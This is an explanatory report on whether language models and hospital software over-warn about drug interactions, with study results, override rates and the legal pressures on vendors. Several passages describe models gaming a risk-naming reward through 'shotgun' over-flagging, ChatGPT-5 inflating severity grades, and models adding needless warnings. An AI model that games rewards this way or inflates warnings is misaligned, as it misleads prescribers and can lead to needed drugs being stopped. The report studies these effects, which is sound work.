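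Li, Pan and Qi (2026) derive a similar result in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* for a recommender that is not a language model. Their penalty lowers the scores of drugs that interact with the rest of the set more than average and raises those of drugs that interact less. They also adjust the penalty's strength during training, depending on how many interacting pairs the model's predictions contain.

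In both systems the penalty changes which drugs the model chooses. Writing "these two drugs interact" beside the prescription would not change *J*, *D* or *U*, so these experiments can't show whether a checker causes over-warning. A falling interaction rate shows that the model prescribes differently, but not how it would advise a patient whose prescription is already fixed.

Some recommenders also write out their reasoning, where a warning could appear. *MediRec* (2025) describes a model that reasons in four stages before recommending drugs. Its GRPO reward checks that all four stages are present and that the drugs match the real prescription, so the model gets no separate reward for mentioning an interaction. *RES-MR* (2026) comes closer to rewarding warnings because it uses known contraindications (reasons not to give a drug) to shape the reward, but the purpose is still to steer the model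 towards effective and safe drugs.

### Rewards for naming risks

Khosravi and colleagues ran the experiment with the most similar reward. Their models flag which of 17 kinds of risk apply to a prescription. During development, the researchers saw what they call "shotgun category overflagging", in which a model raised many flags that did not apply. They responded by deducting points for each false flag.

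This seems to be the closest anyone has come to observing the predicted behaviour with drug risks, but Khosravi and colleagues mention it only in passing. They don't report how many false flags the models raised before the change, and they added a penalty for missing unsafe prescriptions at the same time. The observation supports the incentive argument but doesn't measure the size of the effect.

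The published results all come from the reward with the deductions. Reinforcement learning raised the false alarm rate in seven of twelve models and lowered it in five, compared with the same models after training on worked examples. The seven with higher rates also caught more of the unsafe prescriptions. Three of the five with lower rates caught more too, so a reward for naming risks doesn't have to cause over-flagging.

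Khosravi and colleagues say that false alarms rose in models that were already prone to blocking too much. This fits ShieldGemma-2B, whose false alarm rate was high before any training. It fits WildGuard-7B less well, because that model had the lowest false alarm rate of all after the worked examples, at 3.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 12.8%.

Khosravi and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for each flag. The score for drug interactions changed little, rising in eight models and falling in four, never by more than 4.5 points. The extra false alarms may therefore have come mostly from other flags, though precision can fall without lowering the F1 score if recall improves enough.

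Over-flagging was much worse on records of real patients. For patients with a known hazard, nearly all the trained models raised an average of 2.1 to 3.6 flags per patient, while the researchers' rules identified just over one. Precision was only 27% to 41%. True precision may be higher, because the rules list only the decisive hazards and some of the extra flags could be correct.

Here the main cause was training on worked examples, not the reward. On 538 cases from the US drug regulator's adverse-event reports, Qwen3-4B called 37.9% of the safe prescriptions unsafe before this training. Learning from worked examples raised the rate to 91.6%. Reinforcement learning, which penalised false flags, then lowered it to 74.8%.

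## How much do current models over-warn about drug interactions?

Off-the-shelf models also over-warn about drug interactions. In a study of intensive-care patients, only 11% of ChatGPT-5's alerts were for drug pairs in the two severity tiers the researchers asked about, yet the model missed 25 interactions in one of those tiers. Models made both errors in other studies too, but the balance between them depends heavily on what information the model is given and on who decides which warnings are right.

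### ChatGPT-5 in intensive care

Ceylan and colleagues collected the medicine lists of 101 intensive-care patients in September 2025 and published their results a year later. They gave ChatGPT-5 one list at a time and told it to report only interactions that it classed as major (tier D) or contraindicated (tier X). They did not give it doses, kidney results or other illnesses. It raised 726 alerts, which the researchers compared with UpToDate's interaction checker.

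| UpToDate's tier for the pair | Alerts from ChatGPT-5 | Share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|
| X (avoid combination) | 21 | 3% |
| D (consider therapy modification) | 59 | 8% |
| C (monitor therapy) | 262 | 36% |
| B (no action needed) | 35 | 5% |
| No interaction listed | 349 | 48% |

Only 80 of the 726 alerts belonged to the tiers in the prompt. Some of the others may still have been warranted, because a tier C pair may require monitoring. If every tier C alert counts as warranted, precision rises from 11% to 47%. But ChatGPT-5 had labelled all 262 of those pairs major or contraindicated, and a prescriber who believed those labels might stop a drug when an extra blood test would have been enough. A reward weighted by severity could encourage such inflated grades, but this study involved no training.

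The 349 alerts with no UpToDate entry are harder to interpret. Some may be invented interactions, and others may be real ones that UpToDate omits or that Ceylan and colleagues chose not to count, since they excluded deliberate combinations such as two or three drugs for high blood pressure. No panel of clinicians reviewed the alerts to determine which were real. The researchers describe UpToDate as a comparator and not a gold standard, so the 11% measures agreement with one database.

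ChatGPT-5 still flagged far fewer than all the possible pairs. The median number of alerts was 6, about a fifth of the 28 pairs that the median patient's eight medicines form. If the 25 tier D interactions it missed are in addition to the 59 it found, it found about 70% of them. Picking a fifth of the pairs at random would have found only about a fifth of them, so the model was clearly better than chance at identifying dangerous pairs, though it also raised many other alerts.

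### Why the study's specificity does not measure false alarms

The paper reports a specificity of 52.4%, calculated only from the 84 patients who had a tier D ("consider a change") or tier X ("avoid") interaction according to UpToDate. The researchers treated D as the positive result and X as the negative one, so the 52.4% is the share of tier X patients (11 of 21) whom ChatGPT-5 also put in tier X. It measures whether the model can tell the two tiers apart among patients who all have a serious interaction, rather than how often it leaves harmless cases alone, as specificity usually would.

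The reported positive predictive value has the same problem. It means that 81.5% of the patients ChatGPT-5 labelled D were also D in UpToDate, which doesn't conflict with the finding that only 11% of alerts were in the right tiers.

This analysis left out the 17 patients whose results could have revealed false alarms. UpToDate listed no tier D or X interaction for any of them, yet ChatGPT-5 gave each at least one major or contraindicated alert.

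Ceylan and colleagues report that ChatGPT-5 classified 92.6% of "no interaction" pairs as major. That percentage covers only the 349 unlisted pairs that the model flagged; the model called the rest of those contraindicated. It leaves out the harmless pairs that the model didn't flag, so it doesn't measure how often the model flagged harmless pairs.

The paper also contradicts itself in places. It gives the median number of UpToDate interactions per patient as 0, which would mean that at least half of the 101 patients had none, but it also reports that 84 of them had at least one in tier D or X. The text and the table also differ on which system assigned which grade, and if the text is right, the specificity should be 36.7%. The breakdown of the 726 alerts doesn't depend on any of these figures, but the errors are a reason to want a second study before relying on it.

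A study in dentistry provides some support. According to Ceylan and colleagues, Tayeb and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 on 500 standardised oral-surgery cases, with expert consensus as the reference. The model caught 98.0% of the tier D and X interactions, with a specificity of 56.7%. If that specificity has its usual meaning, the model raised false alarms in about 43% of the cases that had no such interaction.

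### Medication reviews in NHS primary care

A model does much better when it sees the patient's record and a clinician decides what counts as a problem. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England. The model looked for any medication problem that needed action, including interactions, wrong doses and missing treatments, and an experienced clinician judged its findings.

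The clinician found problems in 206 patients, and the model flagged all 206. It also wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 patients without problems, or 16.9%. That is far below 17 out of 17, but the two studies differ in the model, the patients, the task and the reference, so the comparison can't show how much the fuller record helped.

These figures only cover whether the model raised any flag. It identified the problems fully correctly in 121 of the 206 patients (58.7%). In another 57 it mixed real problems with false ones, and in the remaining 28 it listed only real problems but missed at least one. Median precision in the mixed cases was 60%, so a patient can count as a success on the yes-or-no measure even if two of the five problems listed are wrong.

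Normand and colleagues attribute only 25 of 178 failures to factual errors. More often, the model applied a general rule to a patient it didn't suit. For a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped several heart medicines nine months earlier, it flagged each one as missing and recommended restarting them all. It also repeatedly treated drugs applied to the skin as if the patient had swallowed them, a mistake that would lead it to flag a serious interaction between diclofenac gel and warfarin.

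Recognising an interaction didn't guarantee good advice either. One patient was taking methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, with an NSAID. The model spotted the interaction and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician thought it should have suggested asking the specialist, because stopping the drug could bring back a serious illness.

The clinician saw the model's output before judging each patient, which probably made agreement more likely. When Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times on each patient, patients it had not flagged at first stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. At that rate, about 26 of the 71 patients without problems would get a false alarm, rather than 12.

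The sample also contained an unusually large share of patients with problems. If only one patient in ten had a problem and the model's error rates stayed the same, reviewing 1,000 patients would produce 100 correct flags and about 152 false ones.

### Missed interactions

Older versions of ChatGPT seem to have mainly under-warned. *ChatGPT as a Tool for Perioperative Safety* (Lee, Simon and colleagues, 2026) cites research on hospital patients in which ChatGPT-3.5 missed about 75% of interactions but raised few false alarms. Ceylan and colleagues describe another comparison, in which ChatGPT named 80 interactions and conventional checkers named 280.

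Newer models still miss serious interactions. Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, hid one interacting pair in each of 250 lists of four to six drugs and asked GPT-4o-mini, MedGemma-27B and LLaMA3-70B to find it. The models chose the right pair in 69% to 80% of cases. For "avoid combination" pairs, which matter most, the discussion section gives a miss rate of 24–30%, but the accuracies in the results section (74.3% to 80.5%) imply 20–26%.

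Each model had to choose a single pair in this test, so over-warning couldn't help it. A model that missed the correct pair had picked another, and might have named both if it could have written a list. The test also doesn't measure how many needless warnings the models would have added to such a list.

Lee and colleagues got a much better result from the free version of GPT-5. They described 40 invented patients about to have surgery, most of them taking only two or three relevant drugs, and asked about each patient twice. Of the 80 answers, 76 were correct. The paper calls the 80 "interactions", but its figures add up only if they are 40 cases asked about twice. Most of the errors were omissions. One answer, for example, didn't mention that fluoxetine, an antidepressant, affects how the body breaks down methadone.

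All of these patients had a real interaction, and extra warnings did not lower the score. The 95% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 knows the common interactions around surgery, but not that it avoids unnecessary warnings.

A model may also know about an interaction but not act on it when choosing a drug. On the three-option test by Zhao and colleagues, eight models averaged 28.2% on the interaction cases, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. The best, DeepSeek-R1, reached 38.1%. An average below chance suggests that something drew the models to a wrong option, perhaps the way the researchers built each dialogue around the risky drug. The answer key may also contain errors, because the researchers' program decided which option was safe by checking a database.

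Models look better on exams. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 hospital pharmacists, and the leading models matched or beat the pharmacists on some prescription-review tasks. The pharmacists took a two-hour closed-book test, though at work they could look things up.

### Both errors in the same model

The trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards is clearest in Khosravi and colleagues' results for untrained models, because the study measured both on the same prescriptions.

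| Model, before the researchers trained it | Safe prescriptions flagged as unsafe | Unsafe prescriptions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4% | 11.9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 19.8% |

Among the first five models, those with fewer misses raised more false alarms. Llama-3.1-8B did badly on both counts, flagging nearly two thirds of the safe prescriptions and missing a fifth of the dangerous ones.

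Khosravi and colleagues found that removing the patient's profile hardly changed these models' verdicts. They conclude that the models differ mainly in how cautious they are overall and make little use of the facts about the patient. This would explain how the models can both over-warn and miss hazards. If a model can't distinguish which patients are at risk, making it more cautious catches more hazards only by flagging more safe prescriptions too.

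The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be on routine prescriptions, because so many of the safe cases were designed to look dangerous. The cases are also synthetic, and the tests used open models, several of them small. All the interaction studies above tested models from 2025 or earlier, and the results for newer models concern medical advice more generally.

### Omissions in general medical advice

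*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) found that omissions made up more than 80% of AI systems' severe errors in general consultations. The study tested 20 language models and four medical tools that search reference sources before answering, using a benchmark of 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

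Nearly all the models had worse recall than precision, though a model that warns about everything would be expected to show the opposite. But the benchmark hardly penalizes needless advice. Physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. Omitting an action rated 7 or more counts as a harm of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a harm of commission. Actions rated in between don't count as either. An unnecessary scan might be rated low enough to count against a model, but a true warning that changes nothing would probably fall in the middle or match none of the listed actions.

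The automatic grader is also strict about omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it often marks an action as missing when the answer only implies it, and that many of the omissions concern counselling and follow-up. The general models scored higher when asked for complete recommendations. The results are a good reason to worry about missing advice, but they can't rule out that the same answers contained too many warnings.

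*IatroBench* (2026), a study of six models with a preregistered analysis plan, also found more harm from omission than from commission. Average omission harm ranged from 0.79 to 2.28 on the benchmark's scale, while average commission harm was below 0.5 for four of the six models. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Claude Opus had the lowest omission score, but an Opus model also did the marking, which may have favored it.

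### How often do models still add disclaimers?

Estimates of how much models over-warn depend on what counts as a disclaimer. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of language models' medical answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental health questions from 41 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. By their judge's count, 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, but only 11% included a statement that the model was an AI, was not a doctor or was not qualified to give medical advice.

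The lower figure is probably the better one to compare with the earlier study, which seems to be mainly about that kind of statement. But the two studies used different questions and models, so the gap between 0.97% and 11% doesn't show that disclaimers have returned. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern across model generations. Twenty-one of the models included the statement in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%.

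| Type of answer | Advises seeing a professional | Says the model is not qualified |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 85% | 11% |
| To patients and caregivers | 95% | 14% |
| To clinicians | 66% | 6% |

The 85% may be somewhat high. The judge and human coders rated the same sample of answers, and the judge marked 85% as containing advice to see a professional, while the human coders marked 74%.

Not all of this advice is over-warning, because most of the invented patients had conditions such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or anorexia, for which seeing a professional is sensible. The lower rate for clinicians suggests that models adjust this kind of caution to the reader, at least when the style of the question makes it obvious who is asking.

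The audit covered warnings about benzodiazepines, a family of sedatives that can cause dependence, but did not count interaction warnings. Of 541 answers about anxiety that mentioned a benzodiazepine, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug was not a first choice. A physician would want nearly all of those warnings, so the high rate is not a sign of over-warning.

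### Did reward training cause any of this?

None of these measurements shows that reward training caused the over-warning. The studies of off-the-shelf models tested only finished models, with no version from before reward training for comparison. Ceylan and colleagues could not confirm which internal version of ChatGPT-5 produced the answers they collected.

The study's design may also explain the needless alerts. The researchers asked for interactions without giving any patient details that could rule some out.

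The amount of over-warning can also change without retraining. When Normand and colleagues raised gpt-oss-120b's reasoning setting from medium to high, its recall rose from 57% to 62% and its precision fell from 69% to 62%, as measured by their automated scorer. The model found more of the real problems but also reported more false ones.

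## What happened when hospital software warned about too much?

Hospital software gave too many warnings long before language models did. Clinicians dismissed, on average, about 80% to 90% of the interaction alerts they saw. Many of those dismissals were sensible, but some were dangerous. Controlled studies have not shown that the alerts make patients safer, though they don't show that over-warning is the reason.

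### From the order to the override

In a typical hospital system, an interaction alert works roughly like this:

1. A doctor enters an order, say for ibuprofen.
2. The interaction checker compares the new drug with the patient's other medicines.
3. If it finds a match, such as ibuprofen with warfarin, an alert opens. Most alerts interrupt the doctor's work.
4. The doctor either changes the order or overrides the alert and keeps the order as it is.
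5. A doctor who overrides the alert picks a reason from a menu, types one or, in some systems, leaves the reason blank.
6. The software records the alert and the response.

*An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) covers the alerts at a 326-bed hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. That year, 92,272 drug orders produced 7,098 interaction alerts, or about one for every 13 orders. Doctors overrode 6,551 of the alerts (92.3%).

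The most common reason for overriding a warning was "will monitor as recommended" (33.0%), followed by "will adjust the dose as recommended" (27.1%). In another 25.7% of cases, the doctor said the patient had already tolerated the combination, and in 13.0% the doctor gave no reason.

In about 60% of the overrides, the doctor claimed to be following the alert's advice. This can happen because an alert for a tier C pair recommends monitoring. A doctor who agrees will keep the order and arrange a blood test, but the software still counts that as an override.

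Alanazi and colleagues did not check whether the doctors who chose "will monitor" went on to monitor anything, and choosing it may be the quickest way to close the box. They also report no category for "not relevant to this patient", so we can't tell from the doctors' reasons how many of the alerts were needless.

### Is the override rate 80% or 90%?

The newest estimate of the average override rate for drug-interaction alerts is 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). It comes from a review of 44 studies by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 articles and found a rate of 90% (interval 85% to 95%).

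The two intervals overlap slightly, and the difference between the estimates probably reflects which studies each review included. The 2024 analysis also counts only overrides by physicians, while O'Sullivan and colleagues looked at clinicians in general, who can include nurses and pharmacists. Nobody appears to have worked out how much each factor contributes.

The variation between hospitals matters more than the gap between the averages. Rates in the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed ran from 55.4% to 95.7%, and another review of 34 studies found a range of 55% to 98%. The 2024 analysis reports an I² of 100%, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between its studies. (I² tends to be high when each study counts thousands of alerts, because chance then has little effect on any single rate.)

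Override rates can differ even between departments. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) lists a study in which doctors overrode 94% of interaction alerts in the emergency department but 57% on general wards. Neither pooled average would have been a good estimate of the rate in either setting.

### When is an override a mistake?

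An override is a mistake only if the prescriber then failed to do something the patient needed. The software's records can't show whether that happened, because they use the same label for very different situations.

| What the patient needs | What the prescriber does | Label in the records | Right response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Keeps the order | Override | Yes |
| Closer monitoring | Keeps the order and monitors | Override | Yes |
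| Closer monitoring | Keeps the order and forgets to monitor | Override | No |
| A different drug | Keeps the order | Override | No |
| A different drug | Changes the order | Acceptance | Yes |

Only the first row describes a clinically irrelevant warning. The alert in the second row may have been useful, even though it adds to the override rate.

To separate these cases, researchers read the patients' charts and judge each override against written criteria. Poly and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of overrides, many of which did this. Reviewers within each study usually agreed with one another. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

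The share of interaction overrides that reviewers judged appropriate varied widely between studies. Poly and colleagues report a range of 0% to 95%, although the highest figure for interactions in their own table is 84%. Two of the studies took place in intensive care and had similar override rates, about 92% and 87%, but reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. In a study of outpatients, doctors overrode only 60% of interaction alerts, but reviewers judged only 12% of those overrides appropriate.

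Some of this spread must come from real differences in patients, drugs and software, and some probably comes from the criteria. For example, many reviewers accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason, but a team that demands proof of the monitoring will find far more mistakes. The review lists no criteria for the study that scored 0%.

O'Sullivan and colleagues found rates of inappropriate overrides ranging from 3.2% to over 90%. Suppose doctors at two hospitals override 80 of every 100 alerts. If 3.2% of those overrides are inappropriate at the first hospital and 90% at the second, doctors wrongly override two or three alerts in every hundred at the first and 72 at the second. The override rate alone therefore can't show whether a hospital's main problem is irrelevant alerts or doctors ignoring good ones.

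Overriding alerts inappropriately appears to harm patients. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked at adverse drug events, meaning harm caused by a medicine. According to the review, these events increased with inappropriate overrides in all five.

### Did the alerts help patients?

Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review measured clinical outcomes. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, looked for studies that compared care with an interaction checker to similar care without one. They searched back to 1990 and found eight studies, seven of them randomised trials, with 43,413 patients in total.

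| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| The harmful interactions the alerts targeted | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The alerts seem to have changed what clinicians prescribed, though the lower end of that interval is only just above 1. They did not clearly reduce harmful interactions. Deaths were rare in both groups (0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

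These results are consistent with a large reduction in harmful interactions (an odds ratio of 0.56), but also with a moderate increase in harm.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* is more favourable. Almost all of the 69 studies it covers reported better prescribing, and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported an improvement. But the review also includes alerts about doses, laboratory results and patients' illnesses, which may work better than interaction alerts. It also counts the studies with good results instead of pooling their data, which makes the size of the benefit harder to judge.

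The controlled studies of interaction alerts compared a checker with no checker, so they can't show whether over-warning caused the weak results. Researchers would need to compare a checker that warns a lot with one that warns less, and measure what happens to patients.

Forcing doctors to obey alerts isn't safe, because the option to override exists partly to protect patients who need treatment immediately. One study in the more favourable review tested an alert that made it very difficult to prescribe warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. The alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment.

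### Researchers rarely define alert fatigue

People usually attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, but very few researchers say how they would recognise it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues, in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with an operational definition, or rule for deciding whether fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a proxy for fatigue, which assumes the link between alerts and fatigue that researchers want to test.

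The override rate is not a good measure of alert fatigue. Ten of the 22 reviews reported it, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. If a doctor dismisses 90% of alerts in her first week and 90% three years later, the cause may be a poor database, and her behaviour doesn't suggest that she has grown tired of the alerts.

Ray and colleagues also argue that doctors were apparently still discriminating between alerts in the outpatient study where only 12% of interaction overrides were appropriate. According to Poly and colleagues' table, the doctors overrode 85% of alerts about drugs outside the hospital's preferred list, 60% of interaction alerts and 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs. If they had been clicking through everything, these rates would all have been about equally high. The doctors apparently underrated the interactions, so explaining more clearly how serious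 an interaction is might help more than reducing the number of alerts.

This argument isn't conclusive, because a tired doctor might still respond to the alerts that take the least thought, and a duplicate prescription is easy to recognise.

Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses to alerts from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes. This would distinguish doctors who have stopped paying attention to alerts from those who never had a reason to pay attention. Hospitals would have to judge repeatedly whether responses were appropriate, and nobody has yet validated the measure.

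Interviews suggest that a yes-or-no test for alert fatigue might be too crude. Newton and colleagues (2026) spoke to hospital clinicians for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* and concluded that fatigue lies on a continuum. Clinicians connected it with irrelevant alerts, bad timing, time pressure and too much information from other sources. One participant reported no fatigue from the hospital record system's alerts because they were too ineffective to rely on, though that clinician would presumably have a very high override rate.

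### Relevance, repetition and workload

Doctors might dismiss alerts because few matter, because they have seen the same ones before, or because they are too busy to read them. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

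The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due, and 326,203 drug alerts, which covered interactions and allergies. The researchers tested whether clinicians accepted fewer alerts when they had more work, saw more alerts per visit, or received more repeats of the same alert for the same patient within a year. For six newly introduced reminders, they also tracked whether acceptance fell over time.

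| Possible cause | Result for care reminders | Result for drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| More patients or visits per year | No association | No association |
| More alerts of that kind per visit | Acceptance 30% lower for each extra reminder | No clear association |
| More repeats for the same patient | Acceptance 10% lower for each 5-point rise in the share of repeats | Similar size, but not statistically significant after adjustment |
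| Novelty wearing off | No general decline | Not tested |

The percentages are relative. A clinician who accepted 20% of reminders would be expected to accept about 14% if each visit produced one more.

A high yearly workload therefore doesn't seem to explain the overrides, at least in these clinics. Ancker and colleagues could not measure time pressure during a particular visit, which is different from yearly workload. New reminders also did not lose their effect over time, with one exception among the six. The effect of a flu vaccination reminder peaked early and then fell, and patients seen late in the season had often had the vaccine already.

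The evidence on drug alerts is much weaker because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for extra alerts to lower acceptance. The median clinician received 966 a year and accepted essentially none.

The low starting point also weakens the test of whether responses decline as new reminders become familiar. These clinicians typically saw more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have grown used to reminders long before the six new ones arrived. Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate did fall, from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks, for alerts asking doctors to refer patients to a clinical trial.

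Almost a third of the drug alerts in the New York clinics were repeats. After overriding the first alert, clinicians overrode later copies 99.9% of the time. It is hard to tell whether they did so by reflex or because they had already made a decision and had no reason to revisit it.

*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* points towards the second explanation. It examined warnings based on how a patient's genes affect the way the body processes these painkillers, known as NSAIDs. Clinicians were more likely to override each additional alert. But previous use of the same drug also had a large influence, and clinicians accepted more alerts when a long time had passed since the last prescription. A doctor whose patient has taken a painkiller for months without trouble has evidence that the patient tolerates it, which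 the alert does not take into account.

Habit may still make over-warning dangerous as well as annoying. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding alerts automatic, so that clinicians also overlook the true ones.

Irrelevant alerts could have this effect even if no one became tired. Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, a tendency to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts matter. If a doctor can recognise them at a glance, she will respond to those 10. If she can't, and responds to 10 alerts at random, she will on average catch only one that matters and miss nine patients who needed something. Her override rate is 90% in both cases.

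The most direct evidence that needless alerts cause mistakes comes from a chart review of warfarin interaction alerts, which Ancker and colleagues also cite. Expert reviewers identified the inappropriate overrides and found only one factor that predicted them, the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. That fits the worry that needless alerts hide important ones, though patients who produce many alerts also tend to be sicker and harder to treat.

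Other research has found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians override. Extra alerts could still do harm by making doctors override the wrong ones, but most studies would miss this because they don't measure whether doctors respond appropriately.

### MedGuard, a system with fewer alerts

MedGuard, a commercial alert system used in a teaching hospital in Taipei (not the MedGuardBench test for language models), has a published override rate far below the usual one. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li studied outpatient prescriptions from January 2021. The system raised alerts on 2.67% of prescriptions, and doctors overrode 545 of 1,409 alerts, or 38.7%.

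It looks like proof that doctors listen when software warns them less often. But MedGuard's records include a category that most override studies don't have, in which the doctor accepts the alert and leaves the drugs unchanged. Adding up the figures for each department gives the following totals:

| Response to the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, and changed the drugs | 72 | 5% |
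| Accepted, but did not change the drugs | 571 | 41% |
| Overrode | 545 | 39% |
| Not accounted for | 220 | 16% |

The departments' alerts add up to 1,408, one short of the published total. If an override means leaving the prescription unchanged, doctors overrode at least 79% of the alerts, almost exactly the average O'Sullivan and colleagues found for interaction alerts. Some doctors who accepted an alert may have monitored the patient more closely, but so may some doctors in Medina whose responses were recorded as overrides.

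The alerts also differ from interaction alerts, which concern two drugs. They flag a mismatch between a drug and the patient's recorded illnesses. In one published example, the drug was atorvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and the recorded diagnosis was urinary retention. This looks more like a missing diagnosis in the record than a dangerous prescription.

Two of the researchers reviewed 500 of the overrides and judged 489 inappropriate. If they are right, doctors ignored good advice even though there were few alerts. But their criteria may have been too strict, in which case the alerts were less accurate than the paper suggests. All three researchers list the company behind MedGuard as an affiliation, so it would be better to have an independent review before drawing either conclusion.

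### Why vendors list so many interactions

The companies that sell interaction databases have a legal reason to include too many interactions. If an interaction missing from the database harms a patient, the patient's lawyer can point to the omission. A needless alert takes a few seconds of a doctor's time, and hardly anyone would sue over that.

According to Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* (2012), lawyers for US software vendors warned them that a missing interaction could lead to a legal claim, so the vendors produced what the article calls massively over-inclusive warnings. Many vendors also wrote contracts that stopped hospitals from changing the severity levels. A hospital that did modify the software could take on more of the blame for any harm, because the vendor could argue that the hospital had contributed to it.

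Hospitals could not easily fix the problem themselves. Chou and colleagues note that the people who run these systems often still have little or no control over the rules in a vendor's database.

Lawsuits over drug interactions seem to have been much rarer than feared. Ridgely and Greenberg searched two national databases of jury verdicts and settlements. In one, a search for drug interactions returned 22 results, of which perhaps six to eight were malpractice claims against physicians over an interaction. In the other, it returned four results, none relevant, while a search for "medical malpractice" there returned more than 10,000. No court had yet applied product liability to computer software.

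The vendors may have been right to worry, despite the shortage of cases. Claims over missing interactions may have been rare because vendors left so few out, or because their contracts moved the risk to hospitals. The searches also reflect American law in 2012, and courts may have taken a different view since.

Listing everything also carries a legal risk. Ridgely and Greenberg point out that a plaintiff could argue that excessive warnings are a design defect because they make the whole system useless for safety. They do not claim to know whether a vendor risks more by listing everything or by leaving warnings out.

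Doctors are in a worse position than vendors, who choose how many warnings to include. Doctors have to read the warnings and may have to explain in court why they ignored one. The software records every warning they dismiss, including the one that later turns out to matter. In an earlier commentary, *Clinical Decision Support and Malpractice Risk*, Greenberg and Ridgely (2011) argued that too many warnings may therefore increase a physician's own risk of a malpractice claim.

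Ridgely and Greenberg favored a shorter list of clinically significant interactions that experts had agreed on. If the profession widely accepted such a list, courts would probably treat it as part of the standard of care, and leaving out a rare or trivial interaction would be easier to defend. The US government had already paid for a project to write one.

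## How far does the hospital experience carry over to a trained model?

Hospital software is a good guide to why a trained model might warn too much, but a poorer guide to how its readers would respond. The comparison rests on an argument with four steps:

1. The people who assess the system look mainly at what it misses.
2. The system therefore warns too much.
3. Readers discount the warnings.
4. The severe warnings lose their effect along with the trivial ones.

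### The pressure to warn

Database vendors include too many interactions partly because they fear lawsuits over omissions. A checker that only gives points for naming interactions puts similar but much more direct pressure on a policy. Lawsuits over interactions seem to be rare, so a vendor has to guess what a court might do, and its editors change their rules slowly and by hand. A policy gets a score for every answer, and training adjusts it after every step.

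The speed also makes the problem easier to fix. Khosravi and colleagues saw that their models were raising too many flags, so they deducted points for false flags and trained the models again. Hospitals often could not even change the severity levels in a database they had paid for.

A hospital database only returns the interacting pairs on its list, but a model writes its own text, so it can also over-warn by adding vague cautions or exaggerating a moderate interaction if the judge rewards that. However, a model can read the patient's record, which most hospital checkers don't use, so it could be more selective than they are if training rewarded selective answers.

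The first step is weaker if the checker is only one part of the training. A developer would probably combine it with other rewards, such as user ratings, and ratings from users who dislike long answers would push the model to warn less.

### One long answer or thousands of alerts

Alert fatigue develops over many alerts, so it can't happen within a single answer. A clinician may see hundreds of drug alerts a year, but someone who asks a chatbot about ibuprofen might read one answer and never ask about medicines again.

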